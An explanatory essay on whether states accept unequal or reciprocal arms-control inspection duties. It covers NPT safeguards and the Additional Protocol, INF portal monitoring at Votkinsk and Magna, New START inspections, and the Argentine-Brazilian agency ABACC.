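# Unequal and Reciprocal Inspection Obligations and Whether States Accept Them

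## What makes an inspection obligation discriminatory, and what does legitimacy mean here?

Many international agreements oblige a state to let foreign inspectors into its factories, laboratories or military bases so that other governments can check whether it is keeping its promises. Some of these obligations apply equally to every party, while others apply only to some. The best-known unequal case is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Five of its parties have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. All the others promise never to acquire them and must open their civilian nuclear industry to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a duty the five do not have.

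Governments were arguing about that difference before the treaty even existed. The argument is easier to follow at the level of two actual plants.

### Almelo and Eunice

Urenco, a company based near London, enriches uranium in Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States with centrifuges it designed. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.71% in natural uranium to the few per cent that most power reactors need. The same technology can produce weapons-grade uranium, which is more than 85% uranium-235.

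Inspectors guard against that at Almelo, in the Netherlands. The plant's licence allowed enrichment up to 6% when the IAEA filmed a visit there for *Inspecting the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2018). The inspector in the film collects samples, checks inventories and verifies enrichment levels, according to the IAEA's accompanying notice, *New Video*. The Dutch government has no say in whether such visits happen. As a non-nuclear-weapon state, the Netherlands has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which puts all its nuclear material in peaceful use under the agency's accounting and inspection.

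Urenco's American plant is at Eunice, New Mexico. The United States has only a voluntary offer agreement, under which it lists civilian facilities and the IAEA may pick from them. Eunice is the only enrichment plant in the 2018 edition of *U.S. Facilities Eligible for IAEA Safeguards*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American civilian plants. But Hanks (2014), in *Impact of Selection of a Nuclear Facility in the United States*, described the country's one reporting centrifuge plant, evidently Eunice, as free of IAEA inspections. The operator submits design information and material accounts, and IAEA staff may visit only to confirm the design. The IAEA's *The Annual Report for 2019* (2020) lists Almelo and Urenco's German and British plants among the enrichment plants under safeguards, but none in the United States. The difference became a little odder in September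 2025, when the NRC authorised Eunice to enrich up to 10%, as Urenco (2025) announced, which is well above the ceiling at Almelo when the IAEA filmed there.

The United States offered the Eunice plant for inspection, and the IAEA has the right but no obligation to inspect it. To save money, the agency applies safeguards to only a few American sites. Urenco's plant at Capenhurst is also under safeguards, even though Britain is a nuclear-weapon state. The United States can take a facility off the list of those it offers for inspection, as Hanks explains, but the Netherlands has no such list and therefore no such choice about Almelo.

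One defence of this is that safeguards exist to catch a state diverting civilian material into weapons. The United States already has weapons, and the NPT does not forbid it to make more, so diversion at Eunice would change very little. This seems right as a defence of the inspection rule alone, but it relies on the treaty's division of countries into five nuclear-weapon states and the rest. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so nothing that happens at an enrichment plant can change which class a country belongs to.

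The defence also does not address the commercial complaint. Inspection takes up an operator's time and can interfere with production, and in the 1960s the big industrial states without nuclear weapons feared that they would bear this burden while their American competitors did not. On 2 December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson responded by pledging that the United States would not ask any country to accept safeguards that it was unwilling to accept itself, though he excluded national security sites. This pledge led to the voluntary offer.

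An inspection obligation discriminates when two states whose activities pose the same danger owe different duties. Whether the discrimination is wrong depends on the reason for it.

### The basic vocabulary

Nearly all inspection begins with a declaration, a state's account of what it has and where. In routine inspection, inspectors regularly check declared sites against that account, usually on a schedule and often only at measuring points both sides have agreed on in advance.

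A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit that one party demands of another because it suspects a violation, possibly at an undeclared site. Managed access rules let the host hide secrets unrelated to compliance during any inspection. For example, the host may cover a machine or choose the inspectors' route, as long as the inspectors can still check what they came to check.

### Five arrangements

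Inspection obligations come in five main forms, which differ in what brings the duty into being.

| Arrangement | Who must admit inspectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal obligation | Each party, to the others, on the same terms | The 1987 US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles |
| Status-based obligation | Every state in a given class, whatever it is doing | Non-nuclear-weapon states under the NPT |
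| Activity-based obligation | Any state whose holdings or activities meet a common test | Chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) |
| Imposed inspection | A state that victors or the UN Security Council single out, without its free consent | Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War |
| Supplier condition | A buyer, as the price of a technology | Pakistan's first power reactor, which Canada supplied |

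Real regimes mix status-based and activity-based duties, so it is safer to classify a particular duty than a whole treaty. Under the NPT, a state's status determines whether it owes comprehensive safeguards, and the size of its nuclear industry then determines how many inspectors it receives. Pakistan never joined the NPT, yet the IAEA counted nine Pakistani reactors under safeguards in 2019, through agreements that cover only the items they specify. The CWC also lets any party request a challenge inspection of any other.

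### Equal words, unequal effects

It is tempting to look for discrimination in the text of a rule, but the text is a poor guide.

According to Liou's *Legally bound* (IAEA, 2022), the agency negotiates comprehensive safeguards agreements from one model document, which its Board of Governors approved in 1971. In 2019 these safeguards covered 125 facilities in Japan and a single research reactor in Ghana. The agreements have much the same wording but impose very different burdens. Few people would call this discrimination, because Japan has far more to inspect.

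The American agreement is a harder case because its text goes a long way towards equality but has produced almost none in practice. It lets the IAEA apply safeguards in all facilities in the country except those with direct national security significance. Once the agency fully selects a plant, the measures are essentially those it uses in a state without nuclear weapons. According to the NRC's page *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, last reviewed in December 2020, more than 250 licensed facilities have been on the eligible list over the years, but the IAEA has inspected only twelve since 1980. (Hanks counts thirteen.) In 2019 the IAEA had 67 facilities under safeguards in Germany and one in the United States, a storage site.

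Power can also make an equal right unequal in practice. According to AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, states have historically not invoked formal challenge inspections when the violator had a great power as its patron. If so, every party has the right to request an inspection, but some are protected from being inspected. The evidence for this is limited, because no party requested a challenge inspection of any state, with or without a patron, in the CWC's first quarter-century. Patronage therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

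Unequal wording can also make a burden fairer. In the 1970s the IAEA introduced a small quantities protocol, which excuses states with little or no nuclear material from most safeguards procedures. Two non-nuclear-weapon states may then have different obligations, but neither has to run a reporting bureaucracy out of proportion to its nuclear holdings. But under the original text the agency could not receive declarations from such states or carry out checks there, so its Board revised the protocol in 2005 to restore both. By the IAEA's count, thirteen states still had the old version in June 2025.

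Capenhurst is another example. Britain's inspection obligation differs in kind from the Dutch one, but inspectors visit both Capenhurst and the Dutch plant. The visits alone might not reveal that the two governments signed different agreements, because the difference would show only if the British government wanted the visits to stop.

### Perceived and justified legitimacy

Legitimacy can mean two things in this debate, and people slide between them constantly.

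Perceived legitimacy is the belief, among those bound by a rule, that it deserves to be obeyed. Researchers can study this belief by asking people about it or watching what they do. The people who hold it are ministers, diplomats, plant managers and voters, rather than the state itself, and they may well disagree. Justified legitimacy means that the rule does deserve obedience. Whether it does has to be argued, by considering whether the states consented freely, whether the unequal treatment serves the rule's purpose, and whether those who carry the burden get a fair return.

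A state can reject a legitimate inspection rule or accept an illegitimate one. A government with a secret weapons programme has a strong incentive to denounce a reasonable inspection as an insult to its sovereignty. Another government may tolerate a bad rule for decades because it needs the reactor fuel, or because its officials haven't thought much about the rule.

*Who watches the watchers*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how easy it is to confuse the two. It judges a regime by whether its authority rests on consent or coercion, and by whether a state can leave without losing everything. These are sensible tests of justified legitimacy. The essay then concludes that unequal regimes are unstable as well as unjust, because they teach excluded states that they need the forbidden capability to be safe. That prediction about behaviour holds only if officials in those states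 see the injustice, care about it more than about what the regime gives them, and have some means of acting on it. The NPT has had two classes of member for more than half a century, and Liou counted 191 parties to it in 2022, so an unjust arrangement can evidently last a long time. Showing that a rule is unfair does not settle the empirical question of whether a sense of unfairness makes states comply less.

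### Reading perception from behaviour

Since officials say many things for effect, conduct is usually the better evidence of what they think. The conduct to look for is:

- refusing to sign
- delaying signature or ratification
- limiting what inspectors may see
- seeking exemptions
- withdrawing
- complying while protesting

None of these is conclusive on its own, and delay is the easiest to misread. In June 2025, 47 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had not brought into force the Additional Protocol, an optional supplement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access. Such a delay is not necessarily a protest. IAEA records from the end of 2023 show that Kiribati, a Pacific island state with no nuclear industry, had signed the protocol in 2004 but not brought it into force. They also show that Equatorial Guinea did not have even a basic safeguards agreement in force, 37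 years after the agency's Board approved one. Overstretched ministries explain such cases better than resentment does. A refusal is stronger evidence of protest when the state has something to inspect, has given its reasons in public, and has stuck to them even when doing so was to its disadvantage.

A state may limit inspectors' access for reasons other than unequal rules. Iran applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006, applied it provisionally again from January 2016 as part of its nuclear deal with the major powers, and stopped on 23 February 2021, as the IAEA (2024) recorded. By September 2025 it had passed a law placing conditions on its cooperation with the agency, which the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025) called "undue". Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021 after the United States had left the deal and restored sanctions, so that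 decision is at least as much evidence of a reaction to the broken deal as of opposition to intrusive or unequal inspection.

The favoured states also seek exemptions, so an exemption does not prove a grievance. For example, the British Additional Protocol (UK government, 2024) requires information about uranium mines only if they are involved in production for a non-nuclear-weapon state.

Complying while protesting is the easiest behaviour to miss, because the protest doesn't appear in compliance figures. The industrial states that objected in the 1960s, for example, won the voluntary offers and then joined. Their protest and later membership show that they thought the rule unfair but preferred it to having no rule.

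### Four questions for any regime

Behaviour shows what officials think of a regime. Asking the same four questions about each regime makes it easier to judge the regime itself and compare it with others.

Whom an inspection rule covers depends on practice as well as text, including which sites inspectors can enter, who decides, and who can withdraw a site from inspection. The Netherlands and the United States differ greatly on these points, even though both have agreements with the same agency.

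One test of an inspection obligation's legitimacy is who wrote it. American and Soviet negotiators drafted most of the NPT and made their own countries exempt from its inspection obligations. States presented with a finished treaty can sign it or stay out. Signing is a form of consent, but a weaker one than helping to write the treaty.

What an inspected state receives in return varies. Under a reciprocal treaty, it can inspect its rival's sites. A buyer that accepts inspection gets the technology. Non-nuclear-weapon states were to get cooperation in peaceful nuclear energy, a promise of disarmament by the five nuclear-weapon states, and some assurance that their neighbours were not building bombs. A country under imposed inspection may get nothing beyond an end to sanctions. The benefits can also lose value after a state signs, as they did for Iran, while its obligation stays the same.

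Judging by a hackathon project described in *Who watches the watchers*, negotiators have tended to neglect the question of who can contest a finding. Meenakshi Neeharika Mangipudi coded 128 arms control agreements for access (the authority to see and inspect), burden (the weight of reporting and compliance) and recourse (the ability to challenge a finding). Access and burden rose almost together across the agreements, but recourse did not keep pace with either. The project was done quickly, and counting clauses cannot show whether anyone uses them or who is subject to them. *Who watches the watchers* acknowledges this limit, noting that the NPT looks almost mild when judged by its coded mechanisms. A right to challenge a finding also does not determine who acts on it. The IAEA's Board can refer a state to the UN Security Council, where the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states each hold a veto.

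When the team split the agreements by number of parties, the two-party ones had more inspection and heavier obligations, while the larger ones offered more room for consultation but weaker powers to inspect. Few treaties have given states both a chance to be heard and an effective way to check what the others are doing.

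## How do reciprocal inspections work, and why do states accept them?

Most reciprocal inspection takes place between two countries that distrust each other. Each has to let the other's officials stand next to things it would normally keep secret. Governments have agreed to this anyway, and a few have kept it up for decades.

### Votkinsk and Magna

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow, made the ban hard to check. It had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters and rail cars.

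The negotiators solved this by putting inspectors at the gate. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, up to 30 Americans could live at Votkinsk and watch the exits day and night for up to 13 years. They could patrol the fence but not enter the factory, and they could weigh, measure and X-ray any rail car big enough to hold a banned missile. Eight times a year they could have a canister opened and look inside.

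The United States had no equivalent plant, because it wasn't building a permitted missile that looked like a banned one. It instead offered a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah, for inspection "for reasons of reciprocity." The plant had made motors for the banned Pershing II until June 1987, before Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty. Soviet inspectors nevertheless monitored the 400 to 500 vehicles that passed through each week, at first using a measuring tape and a fixed rod, according to FAS.

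This was a lopsided exchange of intelligence. The Americans had a real question about what was leaving Votkinsk, while the Soviet team at Magna, Utah, had a much easier one. Moscow probably valued Magna because it gave the Soviets equal standing and a way to answer any bad treatment of their own people. FAS's *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains that almost every right in the treaty was reciprocal, so whatever happened at one plant affected the other. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up how their colleagues in Utah were faring, and the American commanders flew to Magna to see for themselves.

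The matching extended to housing, but not to freedom of movement. The Soviet inspectors moved into a $1.6 million complex with a swimming pool and tennis court in April 1989, about two weeks after the Americans moved into their own permanent quarters. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse at Votkinsk, recalled that the Americans had to ask a full day ahead to leave their 2.5-acre compound and were often refused. The Soviet team in Utah gave talks at service clubs and went to sports events, though always with an escort.

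The arrangement nearly broke down in March 1990. Soviet officials had objected to the American X-ray scanner, partly on safety grounds, and on 9 March they began sending missiles out without letting the Americans scan them. The inspectors measured the rail cars by hand, took photographs and had one canister opened. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both governments spent five days at Votkinsk working on the problem. According to FAS, the scanner was running under revised procedures by the end of the month.

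Inspections under the treaty continued for the full 13 years, until 2001, so they outlasted the Soviet Union by almost a decade.

### New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and replaced resident inspectors with short visits. Each country could make up to 18 visits a year, of two types.

Ten of the 18 inspections were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed weapons. The host first declared how many re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry the warheads, sat on each missile at the base. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the host could cover the re-entry vehicles, but their number had to be obvious. The other eight were Type Two inspections, at sites that held only non-deployed systems, such as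 missiles in storage.

The chance of detecting cheating by counting the warheads on ten missiles a year depends on how many missiles are overloaded. Suppose a state secretly overloaded one missile in ten, and the inspectors chose at random. They would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of picking at least one overloaded missile. If the state overloaded only one in a hundred, the chance would fall to about 10%. The visits were therefore fairly good at exposing militarily significant cheating but poor at exposing a handful of extra warheads. Satellites supplemented the visits, and twice-yearly data exchanges gave the inspectors a declaration to check.

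Both countries made full use of their right to inspect. Each carried out all 18 of its allotted inspections in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators, told reporters that when the Russians declared an inspection, the Americans would declare one about a day later. By the time the visits stopped, the two sides had carried out 328 inspections, almost exactly the maximum of 324 for nine full treaty years at 36 a year.

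Both sides paused the visits in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia argued that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States. The State Department replied that the inspectors had the visas, aircraft and flight routes they needed, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

In February 2023, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty altogether. FAS's *The Aftermath* (2026) reports that he said Russia would return only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine, and that he wanted France and Britain included in future arms talks. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) also cites problems in the treaty's implementation as a reason for the suspension.

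The United States retaliated by withholding its own data starting in March 2023 and its notifications about missiles and launchers starting in June, and called both steps lawful countermeasures. Russia did not return to compliance. According to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), American officials were highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. The department conceded that inspections would not have removed all doubt, but without them it could not count the warheads on a Russian missile on site.

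Russia promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits throughout the suspension. Before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, Russia also offered to keep to the limits for another year without verification. President Donald Trump called this a good idea but apparently never replied formally before the deadline. Russia's promise and offer suggest that it still saw some use in the limits and was withholding inspections to put pressure on Washington.

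### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil have never had nuclear weapons, but in the 1970s and early 1980s their military governments both pursued advanced nuclear programmes. Both countries had stayed out of the NPT, which they considered discriminatory, and each had reason to wonder what the other was doing.

Argentina and Brazil signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, and the civilian presidents who followed expanded that cooperation. In 1987 Argentina showed a Brazilian delegation its enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, and a few months later the Brazilians showed the Argentines theirs at Iperó. In 1990 technicians from both countries began writing a common set of accounting rules. Marco Marzo, a Brazilian who took part, recalled in a talk that appears in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session* that the plan at that stage was for each country's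 nuclear commission to inspect the other's plants. He said nobody had mentioned a new agency or the IAEA.

In July 1991 Brazil and Argentina created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), with headquarters in Rio de Janeiro. Its senior posts are paired, with one Brazilian and one Argentine in each pair, and the top job alternates between the two countries every year. Most of its inspectors have regular jobs in their own country's nuclear industry, and ABACC calls them up for missions to inspect the other country's plants. When Marzo spoke in the mid-1990s, ABACC usually tried to pair a safeguards specialist, who would check the books and measurements, with someone who knew that kind of plant well enough to spot an undeclared change in its design.

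The hardest site was a Brazilian enrichment plant on a naval base, where ABACC began unannounced inspections in 1995. Marzo's Argentine counterpart would tell him only that a visit was likely in the next month or so. Argentine inspectors then flew in without needing visas, and the operator could keep them waiting for two hours at most.

ABACC still does this work. In 2020 it carried out 114 inspections and 70 visits to check plant designs, according to *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022). The two governments split its budget of about $5 million a year equally.

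The IAEA joined the inspections through an agreement with Argentina, Brazil and ABACC, signed in December 1991 and in force since March 1994. Under the *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), ABACC collects the operators' reports and passes the accounts to the IAEA. The agency must verify ABACC's findings with its own measurements but also avoid unnecessary duplication, which is hard to do while remaining independent. Marzo complained that five or six inspectors crowded into a tiny laboratory that held a few kilograms of uranium. He said IAEA staff insisted on using their own measuring instruments until one broke and they borrowed ABACC's.

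The two rivals, Argentina and Brazil, trusted ABACC more than inspection by the IAEA alone, partly because of status. Under ABACC each country both inspects and is inspected, so neither belongs to a lower class. There were also practical reasons.

An Argentine inspector has a strong motive to be thorough in Brazil because a Brazilian bomb would threaten Argentina first. Marzo said the inspectors felt this responsibility and took pride in it. The nuclear communities were also so small that most people capable of running a secret programme already knew each other.

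Access seems to have been easier as well. Argentina let ABACC look over an abandoned reprocessing plant, although the plant held no nuclear material and Argentina had no duty to declare it. But Marzo expected Argentina and Brazil to turn the IAEA away from a factory that only made centrifuges. When one operator refused to give ABACC's inspectors some information, the dispute went to that country's president, and ABACC had its answer within a week. Marzo thought the same dispute could take the IAEA years to resolve.

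Marzo was an ABACC officer and, unsurprisingly, thought well of the system, but he admitted that he didn't know what would happen if relations between the two countries went bad. An insider might also not dwell on the risk that two friendly neighbours could cover for each other, which gives other countries little reason to take their word. The IAEA's independent measurements and its power to refer a violation to the UN Security Council help with that. Brazil has still had disputes with the agency over how much to show.

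### What each side gets out of it

Under reciprocal inspection, each government gives up some secrecy in exchange for the right to inspect its rival. It will accept if it expects to gain more from what it learns than it loses from what it reveals. It also has an incentive to moderate its demands, because it must grant the same access to its rival. This may be one reason why the inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna stayed outside the factories.

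Either side can enforce a reciprocal inspection agreement without a court or a vote. If one side refuses to admit inspectors, the other can do the same the next day. A non-nuclear-weapon state has no such recourse under the NPT because it has no inspectors of its own in American plants.

But the threat of retaliation works only while both governments still want the access. In 1990 Moscow and Washington both wanted the INF Treaty to succeed and were negotiating another treaty on long-range missiles, so the dispute over the scanner lasted a few weeks. In 2023 Russia cared more about Ukraine than about counting American warheads. American retaliation deprived Russia of information about American forces, but it didn't reopen any Russian bases to inspectors.

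### Where reciprocity runs out

Good relations, rather than reciprocity, may explain why states accepted these inspections. The INF Treaty came as US-Soviet relations were improving under Gorbachev, and ABACC came after a decade of growing cooperation between Argentina and Brazil. Countries that are ready for mutual inspection may no longer need it very much.

New START is a partial counterexample to this. Relations between Washington and Moscow deteriorated after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, yet inspectors kept making their 18 visits a year until the pandemic. Reciprocal inspection survived that hostility, but it did not survive Russia's war with Ukraine, in which the United States was arming Ukraine. *The Aftermath* considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit one another's sites any time soon, and looks instead at agreements that states could verify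 by satellite.

A second difficulty is that the parties need roughly comparable things to show. Argentina and Brazil had them. Marzo listed 37 sites under ABACC safeguards in Argentina and 30 in Brazil. China's arsenal, however, is much smaller than that of the United States. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). In February 2026 a Chinese spokesman gave this gap as the reason for staying out of disarmament talks. Equal inspection would probably also be riskier for China, because a country with few missiles has more to lose by showing a rival where they are.

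China may be softening this position. Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts when he met Trump and Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The three promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set out no steps towards limits or inspections.

Magna shows that negotiators can get around a mismatch at a single site if the wider relationship is balanced. A mismatch is harder to get around when only one side has nuclear weapons. For this reason, Dunlap doubts that an ABACC-style system would work between Israel and Iran or between the two Koreas, and wonders whether India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, might be better candidates.

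Two parties form only one pair, but the 191 parties to the NPT form 18,145, and nobody could run that many mutual inspection programmes. Large treaties therefore tend to assign inspections to an organisation.

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) used Uppsala University's database of arms control agreements to study 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases, and an institution supplied the inspectors in 4.9%. In multilateral agreements, the institutional share was 47.4%. Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties.

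The pattern is plausible, but the numbers behind it are small. If every mechanism counts as either bilateral or multilateral, the percentages fit only a split of 61 bilateral mechanisms, three with institutional inspectors, and 38 multilateral ones, 18 with institutional inspectors. Reclassifying two or three bilateral mechanisms would considerably change the tenfold difference between these shares. ABACC is hard to classify because it is an institution whose inspectors are the two parties' own citizens.

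The analysis also counts mechanisms, so a treaty with five weighs five times as much as a treaty with one. The bilateral treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues name are all between Washington and Moscow, so the 95% may reflect those two governments as much as bilateral agreements in general. The analysis also came out of a two-day research event. It is decent evidence that large treaties more often use a common inspectorate, but it contains nothing on whether states accept a common inspectorate more willingly than each other's inspectors.

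## What must non-nuclear-weapon states open to inspectors that nuclear-weapon states need not?

The NPT relies on a common inspectorate, the IAEA, which reports that its staff carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites in 2024. Hiroshima Prefecture's yearly survey of nuclear policy (2026) lists only ten facilities under safeguards in the five nuclear-weapon states that year, although those states run more than half of the world's power reactors.

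### Article III

Article III.1 of the NPT obliges each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, on its territory or anywhere else under its control. It places no such duty on the five nuclear-weapon states.

The second paragraph binds every party, but only as an exporter. No party may supply nuclear material, or equipment for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material will be under safeguards there. The NPT therefore requires safeguards on French fuel sent to Japan but not on the same fuel sent to the United States.

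The article also requires that safeguards not hamper a country's economic or technological development, and that each non-nuclear-weapon state have an agreement with the IAEA in force within 18 months of starting negotiations. Some states have taken much longer. Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force only in 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

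### The commercial complaint and Johnson's offer

West Germany, Japan and Italy had nuclear industries that hoped to compete with American and British ones, and their governments disliked the draft of this article. They objected to the burden on operators and feared that inspectors would take the details of a new reactor design home, possibly to a competitor's country. West Germany and Italy already admitted inspectors from Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, and did not want a second set. Japan did not want worse terms than the Europeans got.

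Some West Germans objected to the draft treaty for reasons that went well beyond commerce. Former chancellor Konrad Adenauer called it the "Morgenthau Plan squared", referring to an American wartime proposal to strip Germany of its heavy industry.

Johnson made his pledge in December 1967, and Britain made a similar offer two days later. The other three nuclear-weapon states eventually followed. *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (Hibbs, 2013) reports that the preambles of all five states' safeguards agreements present the agreements as a way to win universal acceptance of safeguards.

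The American and British offers to accept inspection placed no burden on either country for years. The British agreement took effect in 1978 and the American one in 1980. West Germany and Italy had ratified the NPT in 1975 and Japan in 1976, so all three accepted inspection while the American and British offers were still only promises.

Along with the promise, their large say in what inspection would involve probably helped win them over. The NPT's preamble endorses checking the flow of nuclear material with instruments at "certain strategic points", an idea that West German engineers had pushed. Dozens of governments then negotiated the model safeguards agreement in Vienna in 1970 and 1971. They designed a system for checking known material in known places, which suited operators with secrets to protect.

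### A comprehensive safeguards agreement, step by step

Such an agreement is meant to allow timely detection of any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, as the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* explains. The IAEA sets a significant quantity at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Either amount is roughly what a country would need for a first bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture.

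A non-nuclear-weapon state must first submit an initial report listing all the nuclear material that its safeguards agreement covers. The report is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, and inspectors then visit to check it. The state must also run its own national accounting system, because the IAEA audits a state's records rather than keeping them itself.

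The state must give inspectors design information for each plant: the layout, the process, the routes that material takes and the points where the operator measures it. Inspectors compare this information with the actual building and use it to choose the strategic points where they will work. States originally had to provide these details only shortly before nuclear material arrived. Since 1992 the IAEA has asked for them as soon as a government decides to build.

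Accounting comes next. The operator divides the plant into "material balance areas" and reports everything that enters or leaves each one. From time to time the operator also stops to count what is physically there. The difference between the books and the count is the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose an area starts with 100 kilograms, receives 40 and ships 45. The books then show 95 kilograms. If the count finds 94, one kilogram is unaccounted for. It may be stuck in the pipes, the difference may be a measurement error, or someone may have taken it.

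This works well at a reactor, where inspectors can count whole fuel assemblies, but much less well at a plant that handles material in bulk. A large reprocessing plant can separate 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, so a measurement error of 1% would come to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore also uses cameras and seals. At the end of 2024 it had 1,359 cameras at 231 facilities, and it checked about 25,800 seals during the year, according to its annual report.

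During routine inspections, inspectors compare the operator's records with the state's reports, weigh and measure material, take samples, and check the cameras and seals. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice at plants that process plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and at least a week at most others, though they may make some visits unannounced.

How often inspectors visit depends partly on how quickly a country could make material for a bomb. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how analysts work out each route by which a state could get weapons material, including through secret plants, and estimate how long it would take. The agency checks more intensively for routes that would take two years or less than for those that would take five years or more. By mid-2025 it had applied the latest version of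 this method to 45 non-nuclear-weapon states. It will assess later whether to extend the method to the five nuclear-weapon states, which have voluntary-offer agreements.

If the IAEA decides that a state's information and routine inspections are not enough, it can ask for a special inspection, which may reach places outside the usual strategic points. The state can object, but if the IAEA's Board declares the access essential and urgent, the state must grant it. The agency has hardly ever used this power against an unwilling government. When it asked to see two sites in North Korea in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

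A non-nuclear-weapon state must keep its nuclear material under safeguards until the material is used up, diluted beyond practical recovery or transferred to another country that takes over responsibility for it. Submarine fuel is the one large exception. The NPT bans nuclear weapons but not nuclear-powered submarines, so a state can arrange with the IAEA to take material out of ordinary safeguards to fuel them. Australia and Brazil are negotiating such arrangements with the agency.

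### What the Additional Protocol adds

In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme despite having a comprehensive safeguards agreement. John Carlson, in *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and the Safeguards Standard*, explains that the IAEA missed it because the agency had concentrated on whether declarations were correct, assuming that most countries could not run a wholly secret programme. It had little means of finding out whether declarations were complete. The industrial states' preference in the 1960s for limiting inspections to strategic points probably added to the problem.

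The Board approved the model Additional Protocol in May 1997 to fill this gap. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021), a state with a protocol must tell the IAEA about its whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste sites. The state must also declare every building on a nuclear site, research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment.

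Inspectors can follow up with extra visits, which the protocol calls complementary access. They usually give 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough for a building on a site where they are already working. They can swipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to clean away. At most locations, they can visit only to resolve a question about the state's declarations, and the host can ask for managed access.

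The protocol allows the IAEA to draw a broader conclusion about a country. For 2024, the agency concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 75 countries, all of which had a protocol. For 31 countries with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. Another 61 countries had a protocol but had not received the broader conclusion, because the agency was still checking for undeclared activity there.

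### Why the protocol is optional

Article III requires a safeguards agreement, and by 1997 most non-nuclear-weapon states with any nuclear industry already had one. The Board could ask them to add a protocol but could not require it. In a 2025 resolution that Hiroshima Prefecture quotes, the IAEA's member states repeated the usual compromise that concluding a protocol is each state's "sovereign decision", but a protocol binds the state once in force.

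Carlson, a former Australian official, considers this legal debate misguided. The NPT requires safeguards on all of a state's nuclear material, and without a protocol the IAEA cannot check that it has found all of that material. A state that refuses one therefore keeps the agency from verifying compliance with a duty the state has already accepted.

Good inspection may well require non-nuclear-weapon states to give the IAEA whatever access it later finds necessary, but it is less clear that they agreed to this. If they owe such access, their obligations can grow without a new treaty, while those of the nuclear-weapon states remain voluntary. Brazil and Egypt, the best-known states to refuse further obligations, both object to taking on more while the five nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons.

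Carlson also points out that none of the IAEA's non-compliance cases up to 2021 involved a state with a protocol. This may be because the protocol deters cheating, or because governments planning to cheat have good reason not to sign one.

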